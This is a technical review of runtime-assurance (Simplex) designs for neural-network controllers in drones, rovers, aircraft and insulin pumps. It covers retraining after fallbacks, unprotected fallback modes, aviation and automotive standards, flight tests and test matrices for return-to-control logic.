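Retraining worked far better than continued ordinary training because it concentrated on states near the boundary, where the network had been failing. Progress was uneven. After 20,000 updates, fewer runs would have caused a fallback, but the network ran out of time more often and its average reward was slightly worse. Handing control back at that point would have restored a safer but less effective controller. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the 8 remaining failures are weak evidence of how the network would perform on a new course.

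The artificial pancreas had to keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre in a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin it has already delivered, so the backup can only switch off the pump. The monitor therefore has to reject a dose before delivery if glucose would still fall below 4 with the pump switched off afterwards.

The researchers deliberately gave the network too little training. The backup intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. When they tested the networks without the backup, the original reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The retrained network's average reward was 2.9 times the original's. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each included a fallback and at least one retraining step.

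No failures in 1,000 runs means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3% under the same conditions. The simulation used a simple linear model of the patient and gave the controller the exact amount of insulin in the body, which a real device would have to estimate. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can repair an obviously deficient network when the model is correct. It is weaker evidence that retraining can repair a well-trained network with a few rare faults.

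The microgrid experiment by Damare and colleagues comes closer to that case. Their network caused no fallbacks in ordinary tests, so they searched for small input disturbances that would make it fail. In the simplest configuration, they found such disturbances for 8 of 100,000 starting states, and the backup prevented a violation each time. They then retrained the network after each fallback.

The return rule determined how much retraining took place. With m = 2, control returned after an average of 7 periods, and the network still failed from some of the states used for retraining. With m = 3 and m = 4, the average waits were 11 and 16 periods, and the network no longer failed from any of those states. A longer wait gave the learning algorithm more examples, so a designer who retrains has a reason to delay the return even after the machine is safe. But Damare and colleagues tested the repair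 only on the retraining states, so it may not extend to other inputs.

They also found that retraining worked about as well with the backup's commands as with the network's own shadow commands. This seems to conflict with the pendulum experiment, but here the system also stored the rejected command with its penalty. Using the backup's commands removes the need for a simulation, because the reward comes from the machine's actual response.

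On an ordinary laptop, retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the return condition was met. If the monitor returns control before retraining finishes, the old network resumes control. A designer should therefore include the end of retraining in the return condition.

### What the safety proof takes for granted

Phan et al. and Damare et al. both state that the return rule does not affect safety, because the monitor can always fall back again. This is true only if every fallback succeeds, and the assumptions behind that can fail in several ways.

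The model may overestimate what the backup can do. If a wet floor halves the rover's braking, the rover needs 0.4 metres to stop from full speed instead of 0.2. It would then stop about a centimetre from an obstacle instead of 21 centimetres away, and on a slightly more slippery floor it would hit the obstacle. The monitor would report the rover as recoverable throughout.

A faulty sensor can make it look safe to hand control back. The rover's distance sensors have a range of 2 metres and report 2 metres when they detect nothing, so a sensor that has stopped detecting obstacles gives the same reading as a clear path and easily passes the 0.81-metre test for return. Desai and colleagues likewise assume that the drone's position estimate is accurate within known limits, that all the obstacles are known and that there is no wind. If the fallback followed a sensor fault, the return needs separate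 evidence of recovery, as it would on an airliner, because a large safety margin calculated from the suspect reading doesn't show that the sensor has recovered.

The estimated recoverable region may include states from which the backup cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues checked the edge of their ellipsoid by sampling it with model parameters varied by 5%. They found no such states, but acknowledge that sampling can't rule them out. They also left out the one-step prediction to save computing time, so their monitor reacts only after the pendulum has left the ellipsoid. This caused no failure in their tests, probably because the true recoverable region is considerably larger than the ellipsoid, but it means the system has no strict guarantee.

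The software may also run late. In the 104-hour simulation, the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Each time, the monitor had signaled the switch, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. The safe controllers prevented 109 potential failures, so if the two counts do not overlap, almost a quarter of the necessary fallbacks failed. Desai and colleagues expect that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes, but they did not test one.

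Even a successful return carries a risk, because it can lead to another fallback, which may fail. If one fallback in 1,000 fails and the network causes ten fallbacks an hour, the machine will crash about once every 100 hours. Halving the fallbacks halves that rate. A return rule that prevents repeated switching therefore improves safety in practice, although it adds nothing to the proof.

### When the network meets the same situation again

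A deterministic neural network will repeat its mistake if it returns to the same state, and its average failure rate does not reveal this. In the microgrid, the search for a damaging input succeeded only 0.008% of the time from a random starting state, but the unchanged network always caused a violation from each of the eight states the search found. After a fallback, the designer should therefore estimate the chance of another from the cause of the first, not from the network's overall record.

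An unchanged network can often resume control after an isolated failure. The microgrid's network behaved safely on inputs very similar to those on which it failed, so a slight change in state may be enough. Failures that result from the task itself can recur. If the rover's target is behind an obstacle and the network keeps steering straight at the target, backing away to 0.81 metres only delays the next fallback. The rover's backup reduces this problem by turning to a random safe direction before it moves off, so the network usually resumes from a different position.

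The alternatives to returning an unchanged network differ in what they require and what they cost.

| Response to a fallback | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return the unchanged network | A different state or a passing disturbance | May repeat the fallback |
| Retrain, then return | A correct record of the failure and a sound reward | Changes a network that engineers have already tested |
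| Restrict the network's scope | A way to recognise the dangerous conditions | Loses performance there, and may miss related conditions |
| Lock the network out | A backup that can remain in control or stop safely | Loses all the network's performance |

Retraining is the only one of these that can both restore full performance and remove the cause. But the retrained network is a different controller, so earlier test results no longer describe it exactly. In a fleet, each machine would soon have its own version. Retraining is also dangerous after a sensor fault. If a faulty sensor reports an obstacle where there is none, the system will penalise the network for a correct command and may teach it to avoid open space. The system should not retrain the network or return control to it until the sensor has passed its tests.

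A designer can restrict the network without taking control away completely. The second machine Nesti and colleagues tested was a wheeled rover in a corridor, with three zones around it. When an obstacle enters the outer zone, the monitor caps the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second, and in the middle zone it lowers the cap to 1 metre per second. The network keeps steering, and the monitor lifts the caps once the obstacle is farther away. When the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second, the caps kept the rover safe and it reached the end of the corridor without stopping.

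In the innermost zone, the rover stops, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network may drive again. The same researchers made the return automatic on the pendulum. The difference makes sense because the rover can stand still for as long as a person needs, and that person may see that a box has fallen in its way. The pendulum's backup has to keep acting every few milliseconds, and a person watching could add little to what the measured angles already show.

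Scope can also depend on past failures. A system might record the speed, position and surroundings at each fallback and keep the backup in control whenever similar conditions recur. This works well on a repeated route, for example when a delivery robot always fails at the same ramp. It works less well if the cause is something the system does not measure, such as a wet floor, because the restriction will cover the wrong places.

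A lockout requires the least knowledge of the cause, so it protects best against unanticipated failures. It is safe only if the backup can stay in control. The artificial pancreas does not meet this condition because its backup delivers no insulin. That prevents low glucose, but a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. A lockout in this case would have to switch to a different backup that delivers a conservative dose, or alert the patient to take over.

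The system can apply these responses in sequence. After a first fallback with healthy sensors, it can return control to the network once the state has clearly changed. If a second fallback occurs in similar conditions, it can restrict the network to other conditions and save the data for retraining. After a third, it should lock the network out until engineers have examined it or tested a retrained version. None of the experiments described here compared such a sequence with a simple lockout, so the number of attempts at each stage is a matter of judgement.

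### Letting a learned policy decide when to switch

A designer could also train a second network to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Fixed thresholds don't account for whether the return is worthwhile. If a drone is ten seconds from its destination and about to enter a narrow gap, the learned controller may save two seconds and then cause another fallback. A policy trained on many flights might leave the backup in control until the drone has cleared the gap. Nakamura and colleagues also treat the choice among controllers as a learning problem, within the limits of their dwell time.

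The danger is letting the learned policy judge safety as well. When a machine is too complicated for a mathematical solution, designers can train a neural network to estimate the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues advise certifying such a network before using it in a monitor. High average accuracy is not enough. Their pendulum's monitor runs 500 times a second, so a learned monitor that was wrong in 0.1% of its checks, with errors spread at random, would make a mistake every two seconds on average. In practice the errors would probably cluster near the region's boundary, where the monitor's decision matters most.

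Training examples are also scarce there. A well-designed system rarely comes close to losing control, so its records contain thousands of hours of uneventful operation and very few failed recoveries. If the reward counts lap time but rarely includes a crash, the policy will learn to return early. Simulation can supply more failures, but only those its model can produce.

SOTER's proof suggests a safer division of work. The proof holds whatever commands the learned controller issues after regaining control in the safer set, and it also holds if the backup stays in control indefinitely. Returning control and keeping the backup are therefore both safe while the machine is in that set, and a learned policy can choose between them without weakening the proof. The verified monitor still decides when the backup must take over, and the policy cannot delay it. Berrueta and colleagues divide the work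 similarly when they optimise the moment of switching to recovery. Every option open to the optimiser is safe, so a poor choice only reduces performance.

This arrangement no longer guarantees that the learned controller will return, because the policy may never allow it. Reverting to the ordinary threshold after a time limit would restore the guarantee. The system also becomes harder to predict. An operator can learn that a robot speeds up again once it is 0.81 metres from an obstacle, but may not be able to anticipate the output of a policy that uses dozens of measurements. Testing is harder too, because it has to cover two networks and how they interact. If a fixed threshold already keeps the learned controller in control 96% of the time, as on the simulated drone, the remaining 4% may not justify that effort.

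## Learned controllers that fall back to an unprotected mode

A Simplex system can stay in its verified backup while it gathers evidence for returning to the learned controller. If the fallback has no limits, waiting is dangerous, and handing control to a person does not replace the missing protection. Much therefore depends on which protections the designer has arranged to keep working after the learned controller loses control.

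### Three ways to lose protection

As an example, a neural network flies a drone that inspects building walls, and an operator on the ground can take over with two sticks. A safety filter, a small program between the controller and the motors, keeps the drone at least 2 metres from the wall and limits its tilt. The filter changes a command only if the command would break a limit.

If the network's computer crashes, the operator gets raw control. All the sensors still work, so the filter has the data it needs. A filter placed after the switch between network and operator limits whichever of them is flying, but one that checks only the network's output does nothing to limit the operator.

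The filter can also lose its own data. Without the drone's position, it cannot predict whether the next command will take the drone into the wall, even if the network is still working well. Moving the filter would not help, because it would lack the position wherever it was placed.

Some designs have no filter. The engineers penalised the network during training whenever it flew too close to a wall, and they rely on it having learned to keep away. When such a network disconnects, no separate protection stays on. Reconnecting it restores only a learned tendency to avoid walls, which nobody has verified as a limit.

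| What fails | What can still work | Evidence needed for a return |
|---|---|---|
| The network or its computer | Every limit, if the filter also covers the operator | The network and its computer are working again |
| The filter's data | Limits that use other sensors | The lost data are correct again |
| A network that contained the protections | Nothing, unless the designer added a separate layer | The network is working and its inputs are correct |

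### Twenty seconds without a position

Suppose a drone is hovering 12 metres from a wall when it loses its satellite positioning signal. The signal will return after 20 seconds, but nobody knows that yet. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers still measure tilt and acceleration, and its barometer still measures height.

With raw control, the operator could tilt the drone by 45 degrees. At that tilt, a drone holding its height would accelerate at g × tan 45°, or 9.8 metres per second squared. If the operator pushes the stick the wrong way for one second and then brakes equally hard, the drone travels 9.8 of its 12 metres. With tilt capped at 10 degrees, the same mistake uses only 1.7 metres. The tilt limit does not need the satellite signal, so a fallback that removes the limit gives up protection unnecessarily.

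The distance limit can also outlast the signal for a while. The drone can estimate its position by adding up its measured accelerations, but the error grows. If the position was off by up to 0.5 metres at the start, the speed by 0.1 metres per second and the acceleration by 0.05 metres per second squared, the possible error after t seconds is

e(t) = 0.5 + 0.1t + 0.025t²

Autenrieb (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, describes a kind of filter that can use such a bound. It picks the command closest to the one the controller wants, provided that

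ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here h is the safety margin, ḣ is its rate of change, and α is a function that rises from zero as the margin grows. As with the microgrid's barrier certificate, the margin may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. For the drone, h is the estimated distance to the wall, minus the 2 metres of clearance, minus e(t). If the designer sets α(h) to 0.5h, the drone may approach the wall no faster than

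v = 0.5h − ė

where ė is the rate at which the possible error grows.

| Time since the signal was lost | Possible position error | Fastest permitted approach from 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.5 m | 4.7 m/s |
| 5 s | 1.6 m | 3.8 m/s |
| 10 s | 4.0 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 15 s | 7.6 m | 0.3 m/s |

During a five-second dropout, the network can keep flying the drone under slightly tighter limits, so the system needs neither a fallback nor a return. Just before 16 seconds, the permitted speed becomes negative and the filter makes the drone back away from the wall. By 20 seconds it has to be almost 15 metres away, and after 30 seconds it would have to be at least 28. That works only if there is open space behind it, so the drone also needs a deadline for landing. Descending from 10 metres at 1 metre per second takes 10 seconds. If the operator has not taken over within 10 seconds of the signal loss and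 the drone starts landing then, it reaches the ground just as the signal returns.

Agreement with the drone's own estimate is not a good enough test of the recovered signal, because that estimate may by now be wrong by 12.5 metres. Satellite signals that bounce off a building can shift the computed position by several metres. If the drone is 12 metres from the wall but the computed position is 20 metres from it, the signal passes the test despite the 8-metre error, and the filter would later let the drone fly into the wall. Comparing changes in position with the measured accelerations doesn't reveal a constant offset either, but a short-range distance sensor pointed at the wall would.

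The return should then happen in stages. The filter should start using the satellite position again first, once that position has matched the distance sensor's readings for, say, ten seconds. The network should resume control later, when the drone is far enough from the wall and the operator has approved. If the network returned first, an unverified controller would be flying the drone with a position limit that nobody had checked.

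### Keeping the limits outside the network

The most direct way to avoid an unprotected fallback is to put the limits in a simple layer that does not depend on the network. Autenrieb's filter is such a layer, because engineers can add it to an existing controller without redesigning the controller. He compared the filter with simpler ways of limiting commands in a missile simulation, where it kept the missile within its limits. The simulation used known aerodynamics, so it provides little evidence of how well the filter would work with faulty sensors.

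UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, applies the same idea. When the automated system switches off, the car's emergency braking and stability control must remain active.

A separate layer can still depend on the existing controller. Autenrieb's filter accounts for that controller's behaviour when it predicts what a command will do, so its predictions may no longer hold if a human or a simpler controller takes over. A designer who wants the filter to keep working after a fallback therefore has to verify it with every controller that might be in charge.

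The layer can also act when it shouldn't, as the envelope protection did on Qantas 72. If a filter checks the drone 50 times a second and wrongly intervenes in one check out of a million, it makes a mistake about every five and a half hours. Each mistake may cause an unnecessary swerve, or a crash if the drone is close to a wall.

Berrueta and colleagues raise another objection to filters: a filter steers a machine away from the edge of its safe region even when the controller could have handled the situation, which reduces performance where an aggressive controller is most useful. Their method leaves the controller's commands unchanged until it switches to a certified recovery mode, and they used it on a full-size racing car in the rain. A machine whose only fallback is raw control has no such mode, so a filter is worth the lost performance there.

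### Dropping only the limits that lack data

A fallback that removes every limit at once is easy to build, but it also removes protections that still work. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, can keep some of them. If it loses its position estimate in a manual mode that normally holds the drone in place, it can switch to one that still holds height and levels the drone when the operator releases the stick.

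An aviation standard gives a way to work out what remains. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, deals with Simplex-type designs under the name run-time assurance and calls the backup a recovery function. It defines the conditions the system covers as

D(covered) = D(recovery) ∩ D(monitor)

D(monitor) contains every condition in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, and D(recovery) contains every condition that at least one recovery function can handle. The system protects the aircraft only where the two overlap. When the drone loses its position, the system still covers excessive tilt, but it covers the wall only while the inertial estimate is good enough. ASTM requires designers to use the system only within its coverage, so the drone has to move away from the wall or land before the estimate becomes too inaccurate.

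Selective fallback creates many more modes to test. Four limits that can each be on or off give 16 combinations, which is more than an operator can learn, and 64 ways of gaining or losing a single limit. Grouping the limits by the data they share reduces the number. For example, if all the limits that rely on position switch together, the drone needs only two sets of limits for a position fault.

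Partial protection can also mislead people, because an A330 in alternate law still responds to pitch inputs much as it does in normal law. For a drone, it may be better to disable a limit that works only intermittently than to let the operator rely on it. The display should name the missing limit ("no wall protection") rather than the mode.

### Warning the human and waiting for an answer

The rules for automated cars specify the handover in more detail than those for aircraft. Under Regulation No. 157, a car that can no longer drive itself must first issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing down and stopping with its hazard lights on. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless a severe failure leaves no time.

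The car must keep driving safely in the meantime. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit for the manoeuvre, then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. An automated car therefore needs about 19 seconds of working control after requesting help. If the end of its permitted road is known in advance, the car must request help early enough to stop before that point.

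A drone can give its operator ten seconds of warning only if some part of the system can keep control for that long. The inertial estimate makes this possible. If the motors instead followed the sticks directly as soon as the drone lost its position, the operator would get the warning and control at the same moment. Delaying the alarm by two seconds would avoid alerting the operator to many brief dropouts, but it would leave only eight seconds of warning before the drone starts to land.

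Pressing a button shows that a person is present, but not that they understand the situation. Once the car has asked the driver to take over, Regulation No. 157 requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze, as well as holding the steering wheel. A driver who actively steers can override the system without that check, although the car may reduce the effect of an input that would cause an imminent collision.

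A safe condition can also become unsafe. A stationary car in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and newer versions of the regulation allow the car to change lanes before it stops. A hovering drone drains its battery, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. The designer has to find out how long each holding condition stays safe and specify what happens if nobody responds.

The conditions for reactivation depend on how the automated drive ended. After an ordinary handover, the return is human-ordered. The driver may switch the system on again, but only if its self-check finds no fault, the driver is belted and available, and the road and weather are suitable. After a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the system is latched off until the next engine start. This latch has little downside once the car has stopped.

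An explicit rule of this kind lets engineers test the return to full protection and drivers learn it. But it also builds in the designer's assumptions, as the A330's ten-second test did. If a car stops because of a dirty camera and the driver cleans it, having to restart is a small nuisance. For a drone over water, the same rule could prevent a return to full protection that would save it. A return condition should therefore state where it applies as well as what it requires.

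Regulation No. 157 is binding for the approval of new vehicle types in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. Designers need to check the final text of that regulation and the amendments to Regulation No. 157 now in force.

### What the aviation documents require

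ASTM F3269 is the aviation document that deals most directly with the return from fallback. It requires that the monitor be able to switch from the recovery function back to the unverified one, and that the designer prevent harmful transients during that switch. It only recommends preventing frequent switching. In its example of a successful recovery, the unverified function resumes control when its output is back within the same threshold that triggered the fallback, so a design that copies the example has no hysteresis.

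The standard also allows a human to serve as the recovery function, which fits a learned controller that hands over to a pilot. But ASTM requires a recovery function to be assured, meaning there is enough evidence to trust it. Its output must also be available at the moment of the switch and keep the aircraft within the specified limits. A person who needs ten seconds to understand what has happened can't provide that output in time, and raw control doesn't help them keep the aircraft within those limits.

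One of the standard's own examples takes the opposite view and treats the pilot as the unassured function, because on rare occasions a licensed pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated. The example is an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force uses on F-16s. The system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it when the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain. A pilot who is too unreliable to avoid the ground is also too unreliable to replace every lost protection without help. A human can reasonably be the final recovery function only if an automatic one controls the machine until they are ready.

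ASTM still lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as current. The standard is voluntary, and an aviation authority has to accept it before a manufacturer can use it to show compliance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that included engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German aerospace centre, explained the thinking behind the revision, but the FAA's participation does not amount to acceptance of the standard.

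In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European regulator EASA (2026) asks for a "clear and workable human role", including alerts, override and recovery, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advises authorities to ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. For a drone that has just lost track of its position next to a wall, the answer directly affects how much control the operator should receive. The paper does not specify a handover time in seconds or a condition for returning to full protection.

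EASA classifies AI applications by how much the human does. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with limited or no human intervention. A learned controller with an operator ready to take over would usually be Level 2. EASA's concept papers are guidance, not law, and the current one, Issue 02, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for consultation, which closed on 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026), the method behind many learned controllers.

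The formal rules are less developed than the guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal planned for 2026 will apply this framework to the separate branches of aviation. Until such rules are in force, EASA can attach special conditions to individual projects.

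These projects are still far from flight controls. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA would at first accept only learned components trained offline on labelled examples, and would exclude them from the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. An airliner's primary flight controls normally fall under those levels. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who can ignore them.

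Bezzecchi and colleagues also explain that the FAA's first approvals will cover only "learned" systems, whose networks stay fixed after deployment, and not "learning" ones. That would rule out the method of Phan and colleagues, who retrained their network during a fallback and then returned control to it. An operator could still send the recorded failures to engineers, who would retrain the network and test the new version on the ground.

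Manufacturers also lack a finished development standard for machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing one under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors has the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

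| Document | Status in October 2026 | Provision on handover or return |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Active, voluntary | Monitor must support a return; a human may be the recovery function |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Covers AI that works with people or under their oversight |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft after consultation | Adds operations with a remote or absent human |
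| EASA proposal 2025-07 | Proposed, not in force | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Human factors follow in a separate report |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force where countries apply it | Request, 10-second wait, safe stop, conditions for reactivation |

### Flight tests with a safety pilot

NASA flew a neural network on a modified F-15 in the 2000s to find out whether it could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The network did not fly the F-15 alone. It added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. In one series of tests, NASA simulated a horizontal tail surface stuck in place. With the network active, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but the pilots tended to set off rolling oscillations as they corrected the bank. (The details of this programme and the one that follows need checking against the flight-test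 reports before anyone bases a design on them.)

A limiter kept the network's corrections inside a band that could move only slowly, which let the network adapt over several seconds but cut off sudden jumps. If a correction stayed at the edge of the band for too long, or left a wider fixed range, the system disengaged the experimental mode and the aircraft returned to its conventional control law. The pilot could also disengage the experimental mode, and only the pilot could re-engage it.

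The rule suited an experiment. NASA had simulated the jammed tail in software, so disengaging the experimental mode also made the tail work again, and the pilot lost only a test run. On an aircraft with real damage, the pilot would have lost the network's help when they needed it. The tests therefore support the limiter and the manual re-engagement, but they don't show that a pilot could cope with the fallback in the emergency NASA intended the network for.

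The X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental controllers, has since carried learned agents in much more demanding flights. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force flew 21 tests with them, including mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software between flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they didn't need to during the dogfights.

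The X-62A also disengages an experimental controller automatically if the aircraft exceeds set limits. The safety pilot then flies with the F-16's ordinary flight computers, which have their own limits on angle of attack and load. The pilot must re-engage the experimental controller by hand. The fallback therefore restores trusted protection, as in a Simplex design with a human in charge of the return.

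Saab and the German company Helsing tested a learned combat agent on a Gripen E fighter in 2025, again with a safety pilot. The Gripen already kept its flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, so the pilot could switch off the agent without losing the flight control system.

All three programmes avoided an unprotected fallback, which is good practice but leaves its risks unmeasured. DARPA did not report in its announcement how often the X-62A disengaged automatically or how soon pilots re-engaged the agents. There also appear to be no published flight tests from 2025 or 2026 in which a learned controller lost its position or air data, handed over to a pilot with no protective limits and later took control back. The success of these test flights is not evidence for allowing such a fallback, because every pilot was trained and alert, and had a conventional aircraft to fall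 back on.

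## Testing the return logic

None of those flight programmes tested an automatic return after a sensor fault, so whoever approves a return rule must gather most of the evidence on the ground. The work starts with the written requirements, where a missing rule takes the least effort to find.

### Every transition needs a rule

The reviewer should list every possible change from one mode to another. A system with n modes has n × (n − 1) of these, so three modes give 6 and four give 12. For each permitted change, the list should give the condition that triggers it, how long the condition must last, who orders the change and what limits how often it can repeat. For each forbidden change, it should give the event that lifts the ban, such as landing or a reset on the ground. A blank entry means that the behaviour was either chosen by a programmer or never decided.

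Functions with their own return rules, such as the A330's flight director, need their own lists of transitions. Switching a computer off and on also counts as a transition, because it can erase a fault record or remove protection.

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two ways of running avionics software projects and includes the requirements for an autopilot. The autopilot's airspeed-hold mode should keep the aircraft within 5 knots of a target speed.

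| Change | Published condition | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Off to engaged | An engagement command and target speed arrive; sensors and actuators are valid | What counts as valid |
| Engaged to off | Pilot's command; speed more than 10 knots off target for over 5 seconds; invalid or missing data; failed sensor or actuator | Whether one good reading restarts the 5 seconds |
| Off after a fault to engaged | None specific to this case | Who orders the return, on what evidence and how often |

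None of the eleven requirements for this mode contains a return or latching rule. A more general requirement leaves the engagement conditions to a separate design description, so the rule may exist there. The reviewer would need to ask the designers before calling the omission a defect.

The published requirements allow the flight control computer either to accept an old engagement command after airspeed hold disengages or to require a new one, and the choice could change the aircraft's behaviour considerably. Suppose the mission computer keeps sending the old command. If the flight control computer accepts it, the mode re-engages at the next data update, a tenth of a second later. While the aircraft remains 12 knots off target, the mode disengages again after 5 seconds, so it cycles almost 12 times a minute. If the flight control computer requires a new command, the mode stays off until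 the pilot acts.

If a single reading inside the limit restarts the 5-second timer, the speed could be outside the limit for 49 of every 50 readings without disengaging the mode. The requirements also conflict over missing data. Airspeed hold must disengage when its data are missing, but a general rule lets the computer keep using the last valid sample, with no time limit.

A complete return rule might read as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

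- After an automatic disengagement, airspeed hold stays off until the airspeed has agreed with an independent estimate for 10 seconds and the pilot then gives a new command.
- It takes the current airspeed as its target if that speed is safe, because the old target could demand a large change of thrust.
- After the third automatic disengagement, it stays off until landing.

Umer also gives requirements for a ground collision avoidance system. If the system loses satellite navigation or its altimeter, it enters an advisory-only mode, but the requirements don't state how it leaves that mode. After an automatic recovery, it must return control to the pilot "when safe", which can't be tested without a measurable condition. One warning threshold appears to be reversed, because it calls for a warning when the clearance is 150 feet or more. Trying a few values in each condition would reveal that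 error before any simulation.

*FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a set of formal requirements for an aircraft engine controller, uses a structured language with a place for an "until" clause, which makes the end of a condition explicit. One group of requirements applies from when the difference between two signals exceeds E until it falls below e. If e is smaller than E, the pair provides hysteresis, but the reviewer still has to check the two values.

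### Faults that come and go

A permanent sensor failure triggers the fallback once but leaves the return untested because the fault never clears. The reviewer therefore needs faults that disappear and come back, with gaps both shorter and longer than each timer in the design.

In this example, an aircraft's envelope protection falls back after 1 second of continuous bad air data and returns after 10 seconds of continuous good data. The third fallback latches until landing. New data arrive every 0.1 seconds. The matrix shows the result a safe design should produce.

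| Test | Injected fault | Flight condition | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad for 0.9 s, once | Level, hands off | No fallback |
| 2 | Bad for 1.1 s, once | Level, hands off | Fallback at 1 s, return at 11.1 s |
| 3 | Bad for 1.1 s, good for 9.9 s, repeated for 5 minutes | Level, hands off | One fallback, no return while the fault repeats |
| 4 | Bad for 1.1 s, good for 10.1 s, repeated | Level, hands off | Two returns, then a latch at 23.4 s |
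| 5 | Bad for 0.9 s, good for 0.1 s, repeated for 1 minute | Level, hands off | Fallback |
| 6 | All three speeds fail, then settle together at a false 270 knots | Slowing to 220 knots | No return |
| 7 | Three sensors recover 4 s apart | Climbing | Return 10 s after the last recovery |
| 8 | Real recovery | 30-degree bank, a fifth of full stick held | Return without a dangerous roll or jolt |
| 9 | Real recovery | Slowing, stick held fully back | Stall protection works from the first step |
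| 10 | As test 4, with the computer restarted before the second return | Level, hands off | Third fallback still latches |

The rule fails test 5. The data are wrong 90% of the time, but no bad period lasts a full second, so the protection keeps using them. The designer could make the software fall back when the bad periods total more than 1 second in any 5 seconds. The software fails test 6 if it accepts agreement among the speeds as proof of recovery.

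Timing errors can change the results near a limit. The autopilot in Umer's requirements receives data every 100 milliseconds, give or take 10. Software that counts 100 good readings instead of measuring 10 seconds would return to full protection after 9 to 11 seconds, and tests 3 and 4 could then swap results. The reviewer should run both tests at the fastest and slowest data rates.

These ten tests are few enough to run on the real flight computers, but a wider sweep should run in a fast simulation. Gaps from 0.1 to 12 seconds in steps of 0.1 give 120 values. Combining these with five fault lengths, three counts of affected sensors, four manoeuvres and the stick either free or held gives 14,400 runs. At one simulated minute each, they take 240 hours in real time but only 2.4 hours at 100 times that speed. Such a sweep would have included the pair of spikes that caused the Qantas 72 upset.

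Test 8 needs a numerical threshold for "dangerous". Mansur and Schroeder (1988), in *An Investigation of the Ability to Recover from Transients Following Failures*, quote limits from a US military specification for aeroplanes. For the better levels of flying qualities, the acceleration at the pilot's seat may change by no more than 0.5 g and the roll rate may not exceed 10 degrees per second, with the controls free for at least 2 seconds after a failure. These limits were set for failures, so they are only a starting point for judging a return.

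For a learned controller, the reviewer should repeat the sweep with the exact network that will be deployed and include states in which it has failed before. The tests should also break the assumptions behind any Simplex proof, for example by making the monitor run late, weakening the backup's actuators or adding errors to the measured state.

### From which states can the normal law recover?

Tests 8 and 9 start from two conditions, but an aircraft in a degraded mode can reach many others. Crespo, Kenny and colleagues developed a way to compute a set of conditions from which a controller can recover (*Analysis of Control Strategies for Aircraft Flight Upset Recovery*, 2012). They call the full set the safely recoverable flight envelope. They applied their method to a NASA simulation of a small, remotely piloted model of a twin-engine airliner.

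They first defined a safe recovery with 15 requirements. The load may not exceed 2 g, for instance, the angle of attack must stay between −5 and 50 degrees, and the aircraft must be close to steady level flight for the last five seconds. A simulation from a starting state p gives a value gᵢ(p) for each requirement, and the recovery is safe if

gᵢ(p) < 0 for every i

The method then places a box around the target state, level flight at 80 knots. The box has eight dimensions: angle of attack, sideslip, speed, three rotation rates, pitch and bank. It expands in fixed proportions until it touches a state that breaks a requirement. That state is the worst case, and the size of the box is the safety margin.

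| Strategy | Upsets recovered, of 7 | Safety margin | Bank in the worst case | Requirement that stopped the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed control surfaces, automatic thrust | 3 | 42.1 | 23° | Loss of altitude |
| Basic controller, constant targets | 3 | 35.9 | 20° | Steady final state |
| Basic controller, targets adjusted to the aircraft's motion | 7 | 75.79 | 41° | Yaw rate |
| Aggressive controller, adjusted targets | 7 | 51.52 | 28° | Roll oscillation |
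| Moderately aggressive controller, adjusted targets | 7 | 75.82 | 41° | Yaw rate |

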